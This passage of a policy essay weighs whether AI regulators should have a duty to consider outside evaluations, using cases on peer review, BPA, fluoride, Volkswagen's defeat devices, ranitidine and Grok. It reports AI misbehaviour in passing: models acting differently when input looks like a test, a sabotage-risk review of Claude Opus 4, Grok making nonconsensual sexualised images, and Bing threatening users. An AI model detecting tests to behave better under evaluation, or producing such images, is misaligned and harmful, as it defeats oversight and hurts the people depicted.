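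Its first draft was more centralised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, some observers feared that politicians or regulated companies could control a system run from the White House. The revised version left most choices to the agencies.

Drinking-water law gives peer review a larger role. The U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations* require the Environmental Protection Agency to use the best available, peer-reviewed science. They also require it to publish, as far as practicable, a list of the peer-reviewed studies it knows of that support its estimate of a health effect and those that "fail to support" it. The agency must then explain how it reconciled them. That comes close to a duty to answer contrary evidence, but the agency would not have to list an unreviewed preprint, a paper posted before any journal has accepted it.

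Article 8(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires pesticide companies to submit recent peer-reviewed studies and lets the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) determine which literature qualifies. Because the companies search for the studies themselves, EFSA has issued guidance on finding and selecting them. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, argues that published academic research is generally more reliable than industry tests, most of which are not published, peer-reviewed or repeated by others. Published research is more open, but a company's unpublished study may be larger and better documented.

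In the United States, the argument for openness has been used against academic studies. A rule that the Trump administration's EPA finalised on 6 January 2021 required the agency to give less weight to studies whose dose-response data the public could not inspect. These data show how people's health varies with their exposure to a pollutant. According to E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule*, the rule created difficulties for research that depends on personal medical records. Less than four weeks after the rule was finalised, at the new administration's request, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana struck it down in *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021). He had found that the rule was substantive, whereas the statute the EPA had relied on covers only procedure, so he did not have to decide whether discounting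 such studies was sensible.

Independent researchers can also check confidential data without publishing it, as they did for the best-known studies of this kind. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that people in American cities with more fine-particle pollution died earlier. Critics in industry and Congress demanded the data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and motor manufacturers fund jointly, arranged for an independent team to check the records and repeat the analysis in private. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings. The same arrangement could work for the university's transcripts, which nobody should publish if the 6 answers described as usable really are.

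In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which says that science in federal agencies should be, among other things, reproducible, transparent and "subject to unbiased peer review". According to the American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Gold Standard Science"*, the order also requires agencies to publish data, models and analyses. If an agency read "reproducible" strictly, it could exclude tests of AI models that developers have since withdrawn, because nobody can repeat those tests. Developers would then have some control over which outside tests qualified.

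### Bisphenol A

For about fifteen years, regulators and university scientists disagreed about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics and can linings that can mimic oestrogen. The dispute was largely about which studies to trust. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005) counted the published animal studies of low doses and found that 94 of the 104 funded by governments reported effects, while none of the 11 funded by industry did.

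American and European regulators nevertheless judged BPA safe at the levels people were exposed to. They relied mainly on two large industry-funded studies by Rochelle Tyl and her colleagues, one in rats and one in mice. Both studies followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on written protocols, equipment and record-keeping that the US Food and Drug Administration introduced after finding serious misconduct at commercial testing laboratories in the 1970s. University laboratories seldom follow these rules, which are expensive. A common scoring scheme, published by scientists at the chemical company BASF in 1997, gave its top reliability grade largely to studies that followed such rules or official test guidelines.

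Myers and colleagues (2009) objected that Good Laboratory Practice lets an inspector check what a laboratory did, but can't make an insensitive test sensitive. They argued that Tyl's rats belonged to a strain that responds weakly to oestrogen, and that the untreated mice had abnormally heavy prostates, which could have hidden an effect. Tyl replied that much of the academic work was exploratory. Many of those studies used few animals or a single dose, or injected a chemical that people swallow. Both sides were probably right about the weaknesses they saw in each other's work, because they were looking for different errors.

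In 2012 American government scientists set up CLARITY-BPA to settle the matter. An FDA laboratory raised one large group of rats under Good Laboratory Practice, gave them BPA at five different doses, and shared animals and tissues with more than a dozen university teams, who applied their own methods. The teams did not learn which animals had received BPA until they had handed in their raw data. The project was an unusually careful attempt to combine replication with robustness testing.

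The two sides still disagreed. In 2018 the FDA concluded that its core study showed minimal effects and supported the approved uses, while several university teams reported effects at the lowest dose. Sharing the animals had ruled out some explanations for the disagreement, such as differences in diet or in how the rats received the chemical, but it left open whether a gland change detectable only by a specialist method amounts to harm. Some of the academics still thought the FDA had chosen the wrong strain of rat.

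EFSA then reassessed the chemical under a protocol it had fixed in advance, and considered more than 800 new studies. In April 2023 it cut the amount it considered safe to eat every day for life from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times less. EFSA based the new figure on a university study that found an increase in a type of immune cell in young mice. Germany's risk assessment institute rejected the reasoning and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher, and the European Medicines Agency also disagreed. In December 2024 the European Commission banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

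The academics did not win outright, since two expert bodies that read the same papers thought EFSA had gone much too far. But the dispute shows what can go wrong when regulators accept a certificate of good procedure instead of judging whether a test could have found the problem. AI regulators may soon be tempted to do the same, as evaluators adopt standards like AEF-1 and governments begin to accredit them. A developer could satisfy every item of such a standard with a test that stops after the first refusal.

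### Fluoride

In the fluoride dispute, reviewers spent years on whether the evidence supported the conclusion. American water suppliers add fluoride to protect teeth, at a recommended 0.7 milligrams per litre. The National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, reviewed studies of whether fluoride affects children's brains, and in a 2019 draft it called fluoride a "presumed" hazard to their cognitive development. It asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the draft. Their committee found in 2020 that the program had not adequately supported its conclusion, and in 2021 it said much the same about a revised version.

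The committee found the analysis unclear and inconsistent, and wanted the program to redo the work or explain it better. But it explicitly said it was not calling the conclusion wrong. People who cite the reviews as proof that fluoride is harmless overlook this.

The program dropped the "presumed hazard" label, and further rounds of expert review followed. The final version, published in August 2024, nearly five years after the draft, stated with moderate confidence that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams per litre tend to have lower IQs. It also stated that there was too little evidence to judge the effect of 0.7 milligrams per litre. These conclusions were narrower than the draft's and probably more defensible.

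Campaigners petitioned the EPA in 2016 to ban water fluoridation under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The agency refused, they sued, and the case went to trial in San Francisco in June 2020. Judge Edward Chen put the case on hold to wait for the toxicology program's findings, then held a second trial in early 2024. That September he ruled that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an unreasonable risk, and ordered the EPA to respond with regulatory action of its choice. He said he was not finding with certainty that fluoridated water harms health. But even on a cautious reading of the evidence, the gap between the harmful level and people's exposure was smaller than the tenfold margin the agency normally wants. The EPA appealed in January 2025, objecting, among other things, that the judge had held the case open for new evidence.

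The judge and the National Academies committee answered different questions, so their conclusions did not really conflict. The committee asked whether one document justified one label. The judge asked whether the risk was large enough for an agency to act on, which the Academies had not considered. A regulator that receives a critical review of the university's paper should likewise check what the reviewers were asked. If they found that the paper had not shown its graders were reliable, that is a good reason to have the answers graded again, but not to treat the paper as refuted.

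### Why journals rarely reach AI tests in time

No AI model would still be current after a review as long as fluoride's. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by 17 November OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-6.2. A five-month journal review of METR's report, which would not be slow, would have ended after GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's newest model. Most evaluations therefore come out as preprints, blog posts or company documents. Some reach machine-learning conferences, which review papers over several months, on schedules unrelated to model releases.

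Readers often can't tell what checks a report has been through. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, from developers and outsiders, on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. Only 4 of the 20 stated whether they had been through peer review or any other quality check before publication. Three gave details of how the organisation chose the auditors or of conflicts of interest, and these details mostly concerned people hired as a human comparison group. Seven specified the testers' access, computing power or time. None said what would make its findings out of date.

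The researchers propose an audit card, a standard summary that would accompany an evaluation. It would cover who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The scores measured only disclosure, so they are of little use for judging which evaluations were good. A report could get full marks for the review item by disclosing that it had no review and explaining why. The researchers also concede that small organisations may not have time to prepare a card, and that outsiders can't easily verify its contents.

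Three of the ten specialists interviewed, though, described a problem that such disclosure could ease. People currently judge evaluators mostly by reputation and informal impressions of their work. That works well enough for a well-known evaluator, but not for the university group, which no official has heard of.

The missing expiry conditions matter most to a regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. The university could write that its result applies to the version publicly available in a given week, with a search tool connected, and would lapse if the developer retrained the model to refuse this task.

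### What audits of benchmarks found

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. The most widely used benchmarks get far more scrutiny than any single safety test, so their error rates are a useful warning. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software problems, each with automated checks that decide whether a model's repair works. The problems came from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, which had passed peer review at a leading machine-learning conference. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen problems from it and remove the bad ones, which is why the newer benchmark is called "Verified".

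In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of these, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, so nobody can correct an old score by a fixed amount.

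Specialists reviewed FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, from the start. When Epoch launched it in 2024, it had a sample of the problems reviewed again and estimated that about one in twenty needed correcting. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The two figures may not count the same things, but a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

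In both cases, experts missed the errors through several rounds of reading. Strong models probably helped to expose them, because a problem looks suspect when a model that solves nearly all the others keeps failing it. Safety tests seldom get this kind of check. Their results are also harder to verify than the answer to a mathematics problem, because "usable help" with a laboratory task depends on the graders' opinion of what a novice could follow. Unreviewed safety tests, whether the developer's or the university's, probably have at least as many errors as these two benchmarks.

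### Checking an argument

Some claims about AI safety rest on a chain of reasoning that no single test could settle. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 carried a very low risk of sabotage, or harmful action the model takes on its own initiative. METR reviewed the report and published its opinion at the same time. It agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument and some of the evidence.

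The forum would call this a holistic review. A regulator learns more from it than from a pass-or-fail verdict, because it shows which grounds for Anthropic's case METR thought were sound. If a newer model lacks one of those, the regulator knows that the old reassurance no longer applies. But Anthropic had built the case largely from evidence it had gathered itself, and METR did not repeat the underlying tests. The review could catch a bad inference but was much less likely to reveal that an experiment had gone wrong. Anthropic had already released newer models by the time the review appeared.

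### A condition or a reason for more weight

A regulator could refuse to consider any outside test that hasn't passed peer review. This rule would be simple and would spare a small staff from reading weak papers, which are now easy to produce with the AI systems they criticise. Pesticide and drinking-water law already use peer review in this way for some purposes. Journal reviewers also work for free and know more about laboratory biology than most officials do.

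In practice, a peer-review requirement would exclude nearly everything that outsiders produce about a recent model. Developers' system cards aren't peer reviewed either, so a regulator that applied the requirement evenly would have to ignore the developer's 0 of 200 as well as the outsiders' 6 of 40. If it applied the requirement only to outsiders, it would consider evidence from only one side, as it would under a ban on rivals' evidence.

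Requiring evaluations to pass peer review before regulators consider them would also leave a good deal to luck. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same 882 papers. They disagreed about 23 per cent of them, and about half the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. A conference with limited space can tolerate that, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a regulator learns that a model on sale gives dangerous advice. A competitor could also keep submitting a weak paper until a journal accepted it.

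Regulators can avoid these problems by counting peer review towards the weight of a test, provided that they ask what kind of review it was. A check adds weight to a result by catching mistakes. The official in the last section assumed that 10 per cent of competent groups would report a result like 6 of 40 by mistake. If a journal's reviewers would have caught a third of those mistakes, publication would raise the official's estimate from 44 to about 54 per cent. If specialists graded all 240 transcripts blind and caught four-fifths of the mistakes, a paper that passed would raise the estimate to about 80 per cent, and the regulator wouldn't have to wait for a journal.

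The American bulletin requires review of what the government declares, but lets officials read whatever they like beforehand and makes an exception for urgent health findings. This suggests that a firm requirement makes sense at the point of declaration. An AI regulator could likewise read the university's paper when it arrives, use it as grounds to ask the developer for records, and have independent specialists check the result before imposing a lasting restriction. The regulator, which has the power to obtain both sets of transcripts, would then pay for the review, and only for the few papers that might change a decision.

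Reporting standards can do some of the screening that peer review would otherwise do. An official can check in ten minutes whether a paper gives its prompts, its grading rules, the version tested, the number of attempts and who paid for the work, and could ask the group for anything missing. The developer's own system card might well leave out more of this information.

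## What has happened to tests nobody asked for

Rules for weighing and reviewing outside tests matter only if somebody acts on the tests. In November 2026 the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. It counts how often companies and governments had publicly acted on outside tests of the most advanced AI models. A count can't show how an official responds to an unwelcome result, but three cases, only one of which concerns AI, show this better.

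### What followed 211 findings

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the researchers classed 211 as adverse. A finding counted as adverse if it rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out the dangers they watch for and what they will do about them.

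The researchers then searched public documents for the companies' responses. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for a significant risk, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate response. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say explicitly which finding had prompted it.

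Governments did little more. The researchers documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The university's paper on the dangerous laboratory task would probably count as an adverse finding. It would be counted among the 25 if the developer added a filter and announced that the paper had led to it, but among the 154 if the developer added the same filter without telling anyone, even though the public would be equally safe.

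### What the count leaves out

That example shows the study's main limit. Developers have reasons to fix things quietly, since a public admission can help people who want to sue and may show attackers where to look. The 86 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangers remain, but a better one of how often an outsider, or a regulator without access to the company's records, can find out whether a danger remains. The Belfer Center researchers conclude roughly the same, reporting limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, "attributably and verifiably".

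The researchers also classified the responses themselves. Whether a response is "proportionate" is a matter of opinion, and a developer that made a small change to its filters after a serious finding might dispute the label. Casper had argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, so he already had a view about how companies treat outsiders. That is no reason to disbelieve the count, but having a second team grade a sample of the 179 without seeing the first team's labels would be a useful check.

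It is easy to read too much into the single binding action. For nearly all of the period, hardly any government had the power to order a developer to do anything about a general-purpose model. The European Commission gained its powers over models only in August 2026, the last month the study covers. Many of the 449 reports may also never have reached a regulator, because publishing a paper online does not send it to anyone with a duty to read it. The latest reports had only about three months to draw a response before the study came out.

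The main difficulty in using the sample to study uninvited tests is that it also includes invited ones. METR, for example, labels each of its evaluation reports as a "Partnership" with the developer or as having "No company involvement". Five of the six most recent reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* are partnerships. The exception, from June 2025, covers the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen.

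Developers probably respond to invited and uninvited evaluations at different rates, though it isn't obvious which rate is higher. A developer that invited an evaluator can fix a problem before release and thank the evaluator in the system card, which would meet the study's definition of a response. It has less reason to thank a university group whose paper embarrassed it after launch. But an uninvited evaluator can go to the press, which an invited one usually can't do. The 86 per cent figure covers all third-party evaluations, so the figure for uncommissioned tests alone could be higher or lower.

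The sample also excludes unpublished findings. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, some arrangements for outside assessment contain an exit clause that lets the developer keep adverse findings from the public, so readers learn only that a review took place. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, although METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

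A suppressed finding cannot receive a public response, so including such findings would probably raise the 86 per cent figure. Unrequested tests do not have this problem, because testers like the university group have signed no agreements.

The researchers also compared evaluation organisations with the established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up like those in other sectors. Transport and drug regulators have dealt with well-known tests they did not commission, and even with their powers the process was slow and difficult.

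### Volkswagen's diesels

In 2013 a team at West Virginia University measured the exhaust emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group supported by foundations, had commissioned the work for well under $100,000. The council did not suspect fraud and hoped to show European regulators that diesels could meet the stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

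The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team put portable measuring equipment in the back of each and drove it in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove the Passat to Seattle and back, about 2,500 miles. The California Air Resources Board, the state's clean-air regulator, let them test the cars in its laboratory. Both Volkswagens met the limit there, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it unlikely that the equipment was at fault.

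The council published the results in May 2014 without naming the manufacturers. The Californian board and the EPA first asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars to update their software. For a while the regulators accepted Volkswagen's explanation of the outside test and let the company carry out its own remedy.

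In May 2015 the board's engineers began testing recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road to see whether the remedy had worked, and found that emissions were still too high. The official laboratory test follows a fixed pattern of speeds. When the engineers repeated one part of it over and over, emissions rose as the test went on. None of Volkswagen's explanations could account for this increase.

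The regulators now had leverage, because manufacturers must obtain a certificate before they can sell each new model year in the United States. The EPA and the board made it clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained software that recognised an official test, from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only then. On 18 September the EPA issued a formal notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

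No law obliged either regulator to respond to the university's report. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to order a remedy once it determines that a substantial number of vehicles break the rules, but it lets the agency decide when to investigate. The agency did have to make a decision on the certificates, and the manufacturer had to satisfy it. The report gave the regulators a discrepancy large enough that someone eventually had to account for it. It did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because two cars could not show what hundreds of thousands did, and high emissions on the road could have had an innocent cause.

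The case is also relevant to AI models that behave differently when their input looks like a test. The board's engineers found the software by altering the official procedure until the car no longer detected a test, rather than by repeating the procedure more carefully.

### Heartburn tablets and acne cream

Valisure, a company in Connecticut, started as an online pharmacy that tested the medicines it sold. In September 2019 it petitioned the FDA to take ranitidine, a heartburn drug best known as Zantac, off the market. Valisure reported that a single 150-milligram tablet contained about 3 million nanograms of NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in people. The FDA's acceptable daily limit was 96 nanograms.

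Valisure had used a standard FDA procedure that heats the sample to 130°C, and the FDA objected that the heat itself was producing the NDMA. Valisure had suspected as much and had also tested the drug at body temperature in simulated stomach fluid. It still found large amounts of NDMA when it added nitrite, a substance common in cured meat. The FDA ran its own stomach simulations and found that no NDMA formed.

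The FDA nevertheless told the public about the problem as soon as the petition became known, and it tested tablets itself, using a method without the heat. Its results, published that November, showed at most a few hundred nanograms per tablet, thousands of times less than Valisure's headline figure. Some products were still above the limit, and the agency asked their makers to recall them. Several pharmacy chains had already stopped selling the drug.

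A second laboratory, Emery Pharma in California, petitioned the FDA in January 2020, reporting that NDMA built up in the tablets when they were warm. The FDA tested this too, and on 1 April 2020 it asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the American market because NDMA increased over time even in normal storage, and faster in the heat. It acknowledged that information from outside laboratories had prompted its tests.

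Valisure was wrong about how much NDMA the tablets contained, and probably also about whether the drug produced NDMA in the body. Its petition relied partly on a peer-reviewed Stanford study, which found that NDMA in the urine of ten volunteers rose about 400-fold after they took the drug. The journal retracted the study in 2021. The same year, FDA scientists published a randomised trial with 18 volunteers that found no significant increase. In December 2022 a federal judge in Florida threw out thousands of cancer claims against the manufacturers after finding the scientific evidence for them unreliable. The drug still had a real defect, because NDMA could form in it during storage.

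A strict filter on methods would have excluded the petition, and the FDA might have found the storage problem much later or not at all. But the 3 million figure frightened people who were taking the drug and contributed to years of litigation. The FDA handled this fairly well by saying early on that the figure was too high and that it was testing the tablets anyway.

Valisure then tested skin products for benzene, which causes leukaemia. In May 2021 it petitioned the FDA, reporting that it had detected benzene in 78 of 294 batches of sunscreen and after-sun products. Johnson & Johnson tested its own products and recalled several aerosol sunscreens about seven weeks after the petition. The company had confirmed Valisure's result before the FDA ruled on it. These disputes end much faster when the manufacturer confirms the result itself.

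Valisure's next large dispute went less well. In March 2024 it petitioned the FDA about acne treatments that contain benzoyl peroxide, which can break down into benzene. It had kept products at 50°C for 18 days, to imitate a hot car or lorry, and reported benzene at more than 800 times the FDA's limit in some of them. The agency tested 95 products and announced in March 2025 that more than 90 per cent had undetectable or extremely low levels. Companies recalled the handful that exceeded the limit. The FDA also warned that unvalidated methods at outside laboratories could produce inaccurate results and confuse consumers.

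The two sets of tests partly answered different questions. Valisure examined what could happen to a mishandled tube of cream, while the FDA examined what was in the tubes on sale. AI evaluators have the same disagreement about elicitation. Keeping a cream at 50°C for 18 days resembles the behavior of a very persistent user, whom a regulator might reasonably worry about, but heating a tablet to 130°C is more like testing a prompt that no user would write.

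The FDA checked Valisure's findings even though the company had interests of its own. Valisure sells testing and benefits when people distrust untested products. It also sued GSK, which had developed Zantac, on the government's behalf under a law that gives successful whistleblowers a share of the money, and GSK agreed in 2024 to pay $70 million to settle.

The FDA's rules require it to answer a petition within 180 days, though a provisional answer is enough. The rules did not require the agency to test anything, but it chose to. It had no power to order a recall of ordinary medicines like these, so the withdrawals depended on companies agreeing to them. Companies usually agree, because they take a large legal and commercial risk if they keep selling a drug after the FDA has publicly asked them to stop.

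### Grok's pictures

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X made it easier for users to have its chatbot Grok edit any picture posted there. Thousands of people asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that investigates platforms, analysed about 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It found that 53 per cent showed people wearing very little, most of them women, and that about 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. On 22 January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a larger estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6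 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. It based the estimate for children on 101 images in the sample (101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million).

These were counts of what users had already got out of Grok, so they were not evaluations in the strict sense. Ordinary users had written all the prompts, so nobody could make the usual objection that a specialist had written unrealistic ones. The dispute was about scoring instead. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted photorealistic pictures of adults in swimwear as sexualised, and some of the people pictured may have asked for the images themselves. The figure of 23,000 is less open to that objection, though judging someone's age from a picture is hard.

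The European Commission said on 5 January that it was looking into the matter very seriously. Three days later it ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The order preserved the evidence the Commission would need but did not decide anything. X limited Grok's public image tools to paying users and then, on 14 January, said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Ofcom had opened its own investigation two weeks earlier.

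Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission "may" open proceedings, so no outside report could oblige it to. Its decision to do so also can't be credited to the reports alone. Newspapers had covered the pictures since the new year, ministers in several countries had complained, and any official with an account on X could see examples. The outside counts showed how common the pictures were, which a collection of examples can't do. A handful of pictures might have been a fault that X had overlooked, but half of a random sample was hard to describe that way.

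The Commission's proceedings concern whether X assessed and reduced the tool's risks before releasing it, as the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to do for new features. The counts could not establish this, and the pictures showed only the harm. Proof of a breach, if there was one, would be in X's own documents, so the Commission began by ordering X to keep them.

Reuters later tested Grok directly. In January nine of its reporters gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, telling it that the people pictured had not consented. Grok produced them in response to 45 of 55 requests in the first round, just after X had announced its restrictions, and 29 of 43 in a second round about two weeks later. By then far fewer such pictures were appearing publicly on X. Counting only public posts would have made the problem look nearly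 over, although Grok was still producing the images in private.

X also sued an uninvited tester, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in 2023 over its research into hate speech on the network. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech. By then the group had been defending itself for about eight months, and a university laboratory without lawyers might have hesitated to publish its next report.

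### Triggers and proof

None of the regulators in these cases took the outside result as proof and acted on it directly. The California board spent months doing its own testing and then got a confession. The FDA used its own chemists, and the Commission sought the company's records. The Federal Trade Commission came closer to using an outside test as proof in its case over Workado's AI detector, but the case settled, so no court had to decide whether the test was good enough.

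Regulators have sound reasons to work this way. A company that faces a penalty can attack the test, and an agency can defend its own measurements more easily than an outsider's. The agency can also test more widely than the outsider could afford to, and it can correct the outsider's mistakes. In the ranitidine case, the correction changed the explanation entirely but not the conclusion that the drug should be withdrawn.

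This lowers the standard an outside test must meet to be useful. An official deciding whether to spend a few weeks checking something needs only a fair chance that there is a problem. At the official's earlier estimate of 44 per cent, the university's paper easily meets that standard, though it would be a weak basis for taking a model off the market.

The regulator must also be able to check outside tests. The Californian board had a vehicle laboratory and engineers who knew how to vary a test, and the FDA had chemists who could develop a better method within weeks. A state attorney general who receives a paper on toxic agents has no such laboratory or staff, and might reasonably put the paper aside because nobody in the office could tell whether it was right. The European Commission's new powers to evaluate models put it in a stronger position, if it can find people with the skills to use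 them.

The three cases are famous because they led to action, and there is no comparable list of uninvited tests that regulators ignored. In 2011, three years before West Virginia published its Volkswagen results, the European Commission's in-house research service published road tests of 12 cars and vans, in which the diesels emitted well over the European limit for nitrogen oxides. Most officials blamed an undemanding laboratory test and began designing a better one, which was sensible but took years. A later European Parliament inquiry criticised the Commission and the member states for not having looked for illegal software. The Commission's researchers had official standing and good equipment, and their findings were similar in kind to West Virginia's, but no European authority required a carmaker to explain the gap before approving a car.

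Speed is the other difficulty for AI. Regulators took 16 months to issue a formal notice after the Volkswagen report, under seven months to act on ranitidine, and a year to act on the acne creams. The cars were still on the road by then and the tablets were still in people's homes, but a regulator that tested an AI model at the Californian board's pace would probably finish after the developer had replaced it. The Grok case took about a month, largely because the evidence was public and needed no laboratory testing.

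## Should there be a duty, and in what form

The regulators who followed up outside tests of diesel cars and heartburn tablets could lawfully have done much less. The argument for a legal duty is that the public should not have to rely on regulators choosing well. That argument depends on four claims: outside tests sometimes reveal dangers that developers' tests miss, regulators who are free to ignore those tests often do, the work of examining the tests is a smaller burden than the harm of missing the dangers, and a duty would change what regulators do. Each claim has critics, and rejecting any one of them is a reason to reject the duty.

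Under the duty discussed here, a regulator would have to consider a third-party evaluation and respond to it. The regulator would still decide how much weight to give the evaluation, and could decide to take no action.

### Whether outside tests can guide a regulator

West Virginia's engineers found what Volkswagen's official results had hidden, so hardly anyone argues that outside tests are never useful. The more serious objection is that AI tests in particular are too unsound to guide policy, and some people who work on them share that worry. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about anything beyond the exact settings in which it was run. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers still can't evaluate the simplest kind of AI effectively and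 that accuracy is falling as systems grow more complex. On this view, the university's result of 6 usable answers in 40 attempts is evidence about those 40 conversations and little else.

But these doubts apply equally to the developer's result of 0 out of 200, so they are a reason to trust both tests less and perhaps to run a third. They also weigh heavily against a stronger law that would require regulators to act on outside results without checking them.

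Leicht raises a different problem in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. He compares test results to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Tests usually report that a model did something under certain conditions. People who were already worried focus on what the model did, and people who weren't focus on the conditions. A campaigner would cite the university's paper as proof that the model helps poisoners, while the developer would reply that specialists had coaxed the answers out of it. Leicht thinks this makes such results poor evidence for policy, and he wants testers to say more about how likely a model is to cause actual harm. A duty to answer would not settle the disagreement, but the regulator would at least have to say which reading it had adopted and defend it.

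The wider dispute is about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should wait to regulate AI until they understand how much risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Governor Gavin Newsom used similar reasoning when he vetoed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote that year that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

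Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies disclose selectively; Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study whatever is easy to measure, and many depend on industry money. A high standard of proof therefore favours action on risks that are convenient to study. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and they want governments to start with rules that produce evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American digital rights group, drew on their work when it urged California to adopt "evidence-seeking" policies.

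A duty to consider outside tests should be easier for the two camps to agree on than most AI rules, because it requires little of the regulator. People who want policy to follow evidence have little reason to object to officials considering more of it. Casper, who also worked on the Belfer study of companies' responses to outside tests, wants more of the evidence to come from people other than developers.

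The history of tobacco also provides an argument against the duty. Cigarette makers paid for research that made the dangers look uncertain, and a regulator required to consider every outside study would have had to consider that research too. An AI developer could likewise pay a friendly laboratory for ten reassuring tests and demand a careful response to each. A sensible law would let the regulator answer similar studies together and act before it had finished reading them.

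AI companies generally accept outside testing but describe it as help for the developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors can supply specialised knowledge or extra staff during intensive testing, and their work complements the company's own without replacing it. A duty would matter most for tests that description does not cover, which the developer neither requested nor wanted.

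### Whether regulators need to be told

In the Belfer count, governments publicly took up 40 of 211 adverse findings. This is weak support for a duty, because few governments had the power to act on the findings. The European road tests of diesels in 2011 are better evidence, because no authority made a carmaker explain the results. Evidence against a duty includes the FDA's testing of ranitidine, which it did although no law required it.

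Good regulators probably don't need a duty to consider outside evaluations. The duty is for regulators that have too few staff, or whose government wants the country's AI companies to beat foreign competitors. Their officials have a reason to leave an unwelcome evaluation unread, and outsiders would never know.

Regulators also ignore evidence for good reasons, most often because something else is more urgent. A duty to answer can allow for this if the law accepts "we have other priorities" as a reason. The Commission has given that kind of answer to competition complainants for decades. Having to write and sign that reason may make an official think slightly longer before using it, and anyone reading a year's answers could see how often the office had used it.

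### What the reading would cost

Suppose a regulator receives 200 outside tests a year. If an official needs 10 hours to read each one, check its grading and write a reply, the work takes 2,000 hours. A full-time official has perhaps 1,600 hours a year for such work, so the regulator needs about one and a quarter officials. If each test takes 40 hours, the work takes 8,000 hours and the regulator needs five.

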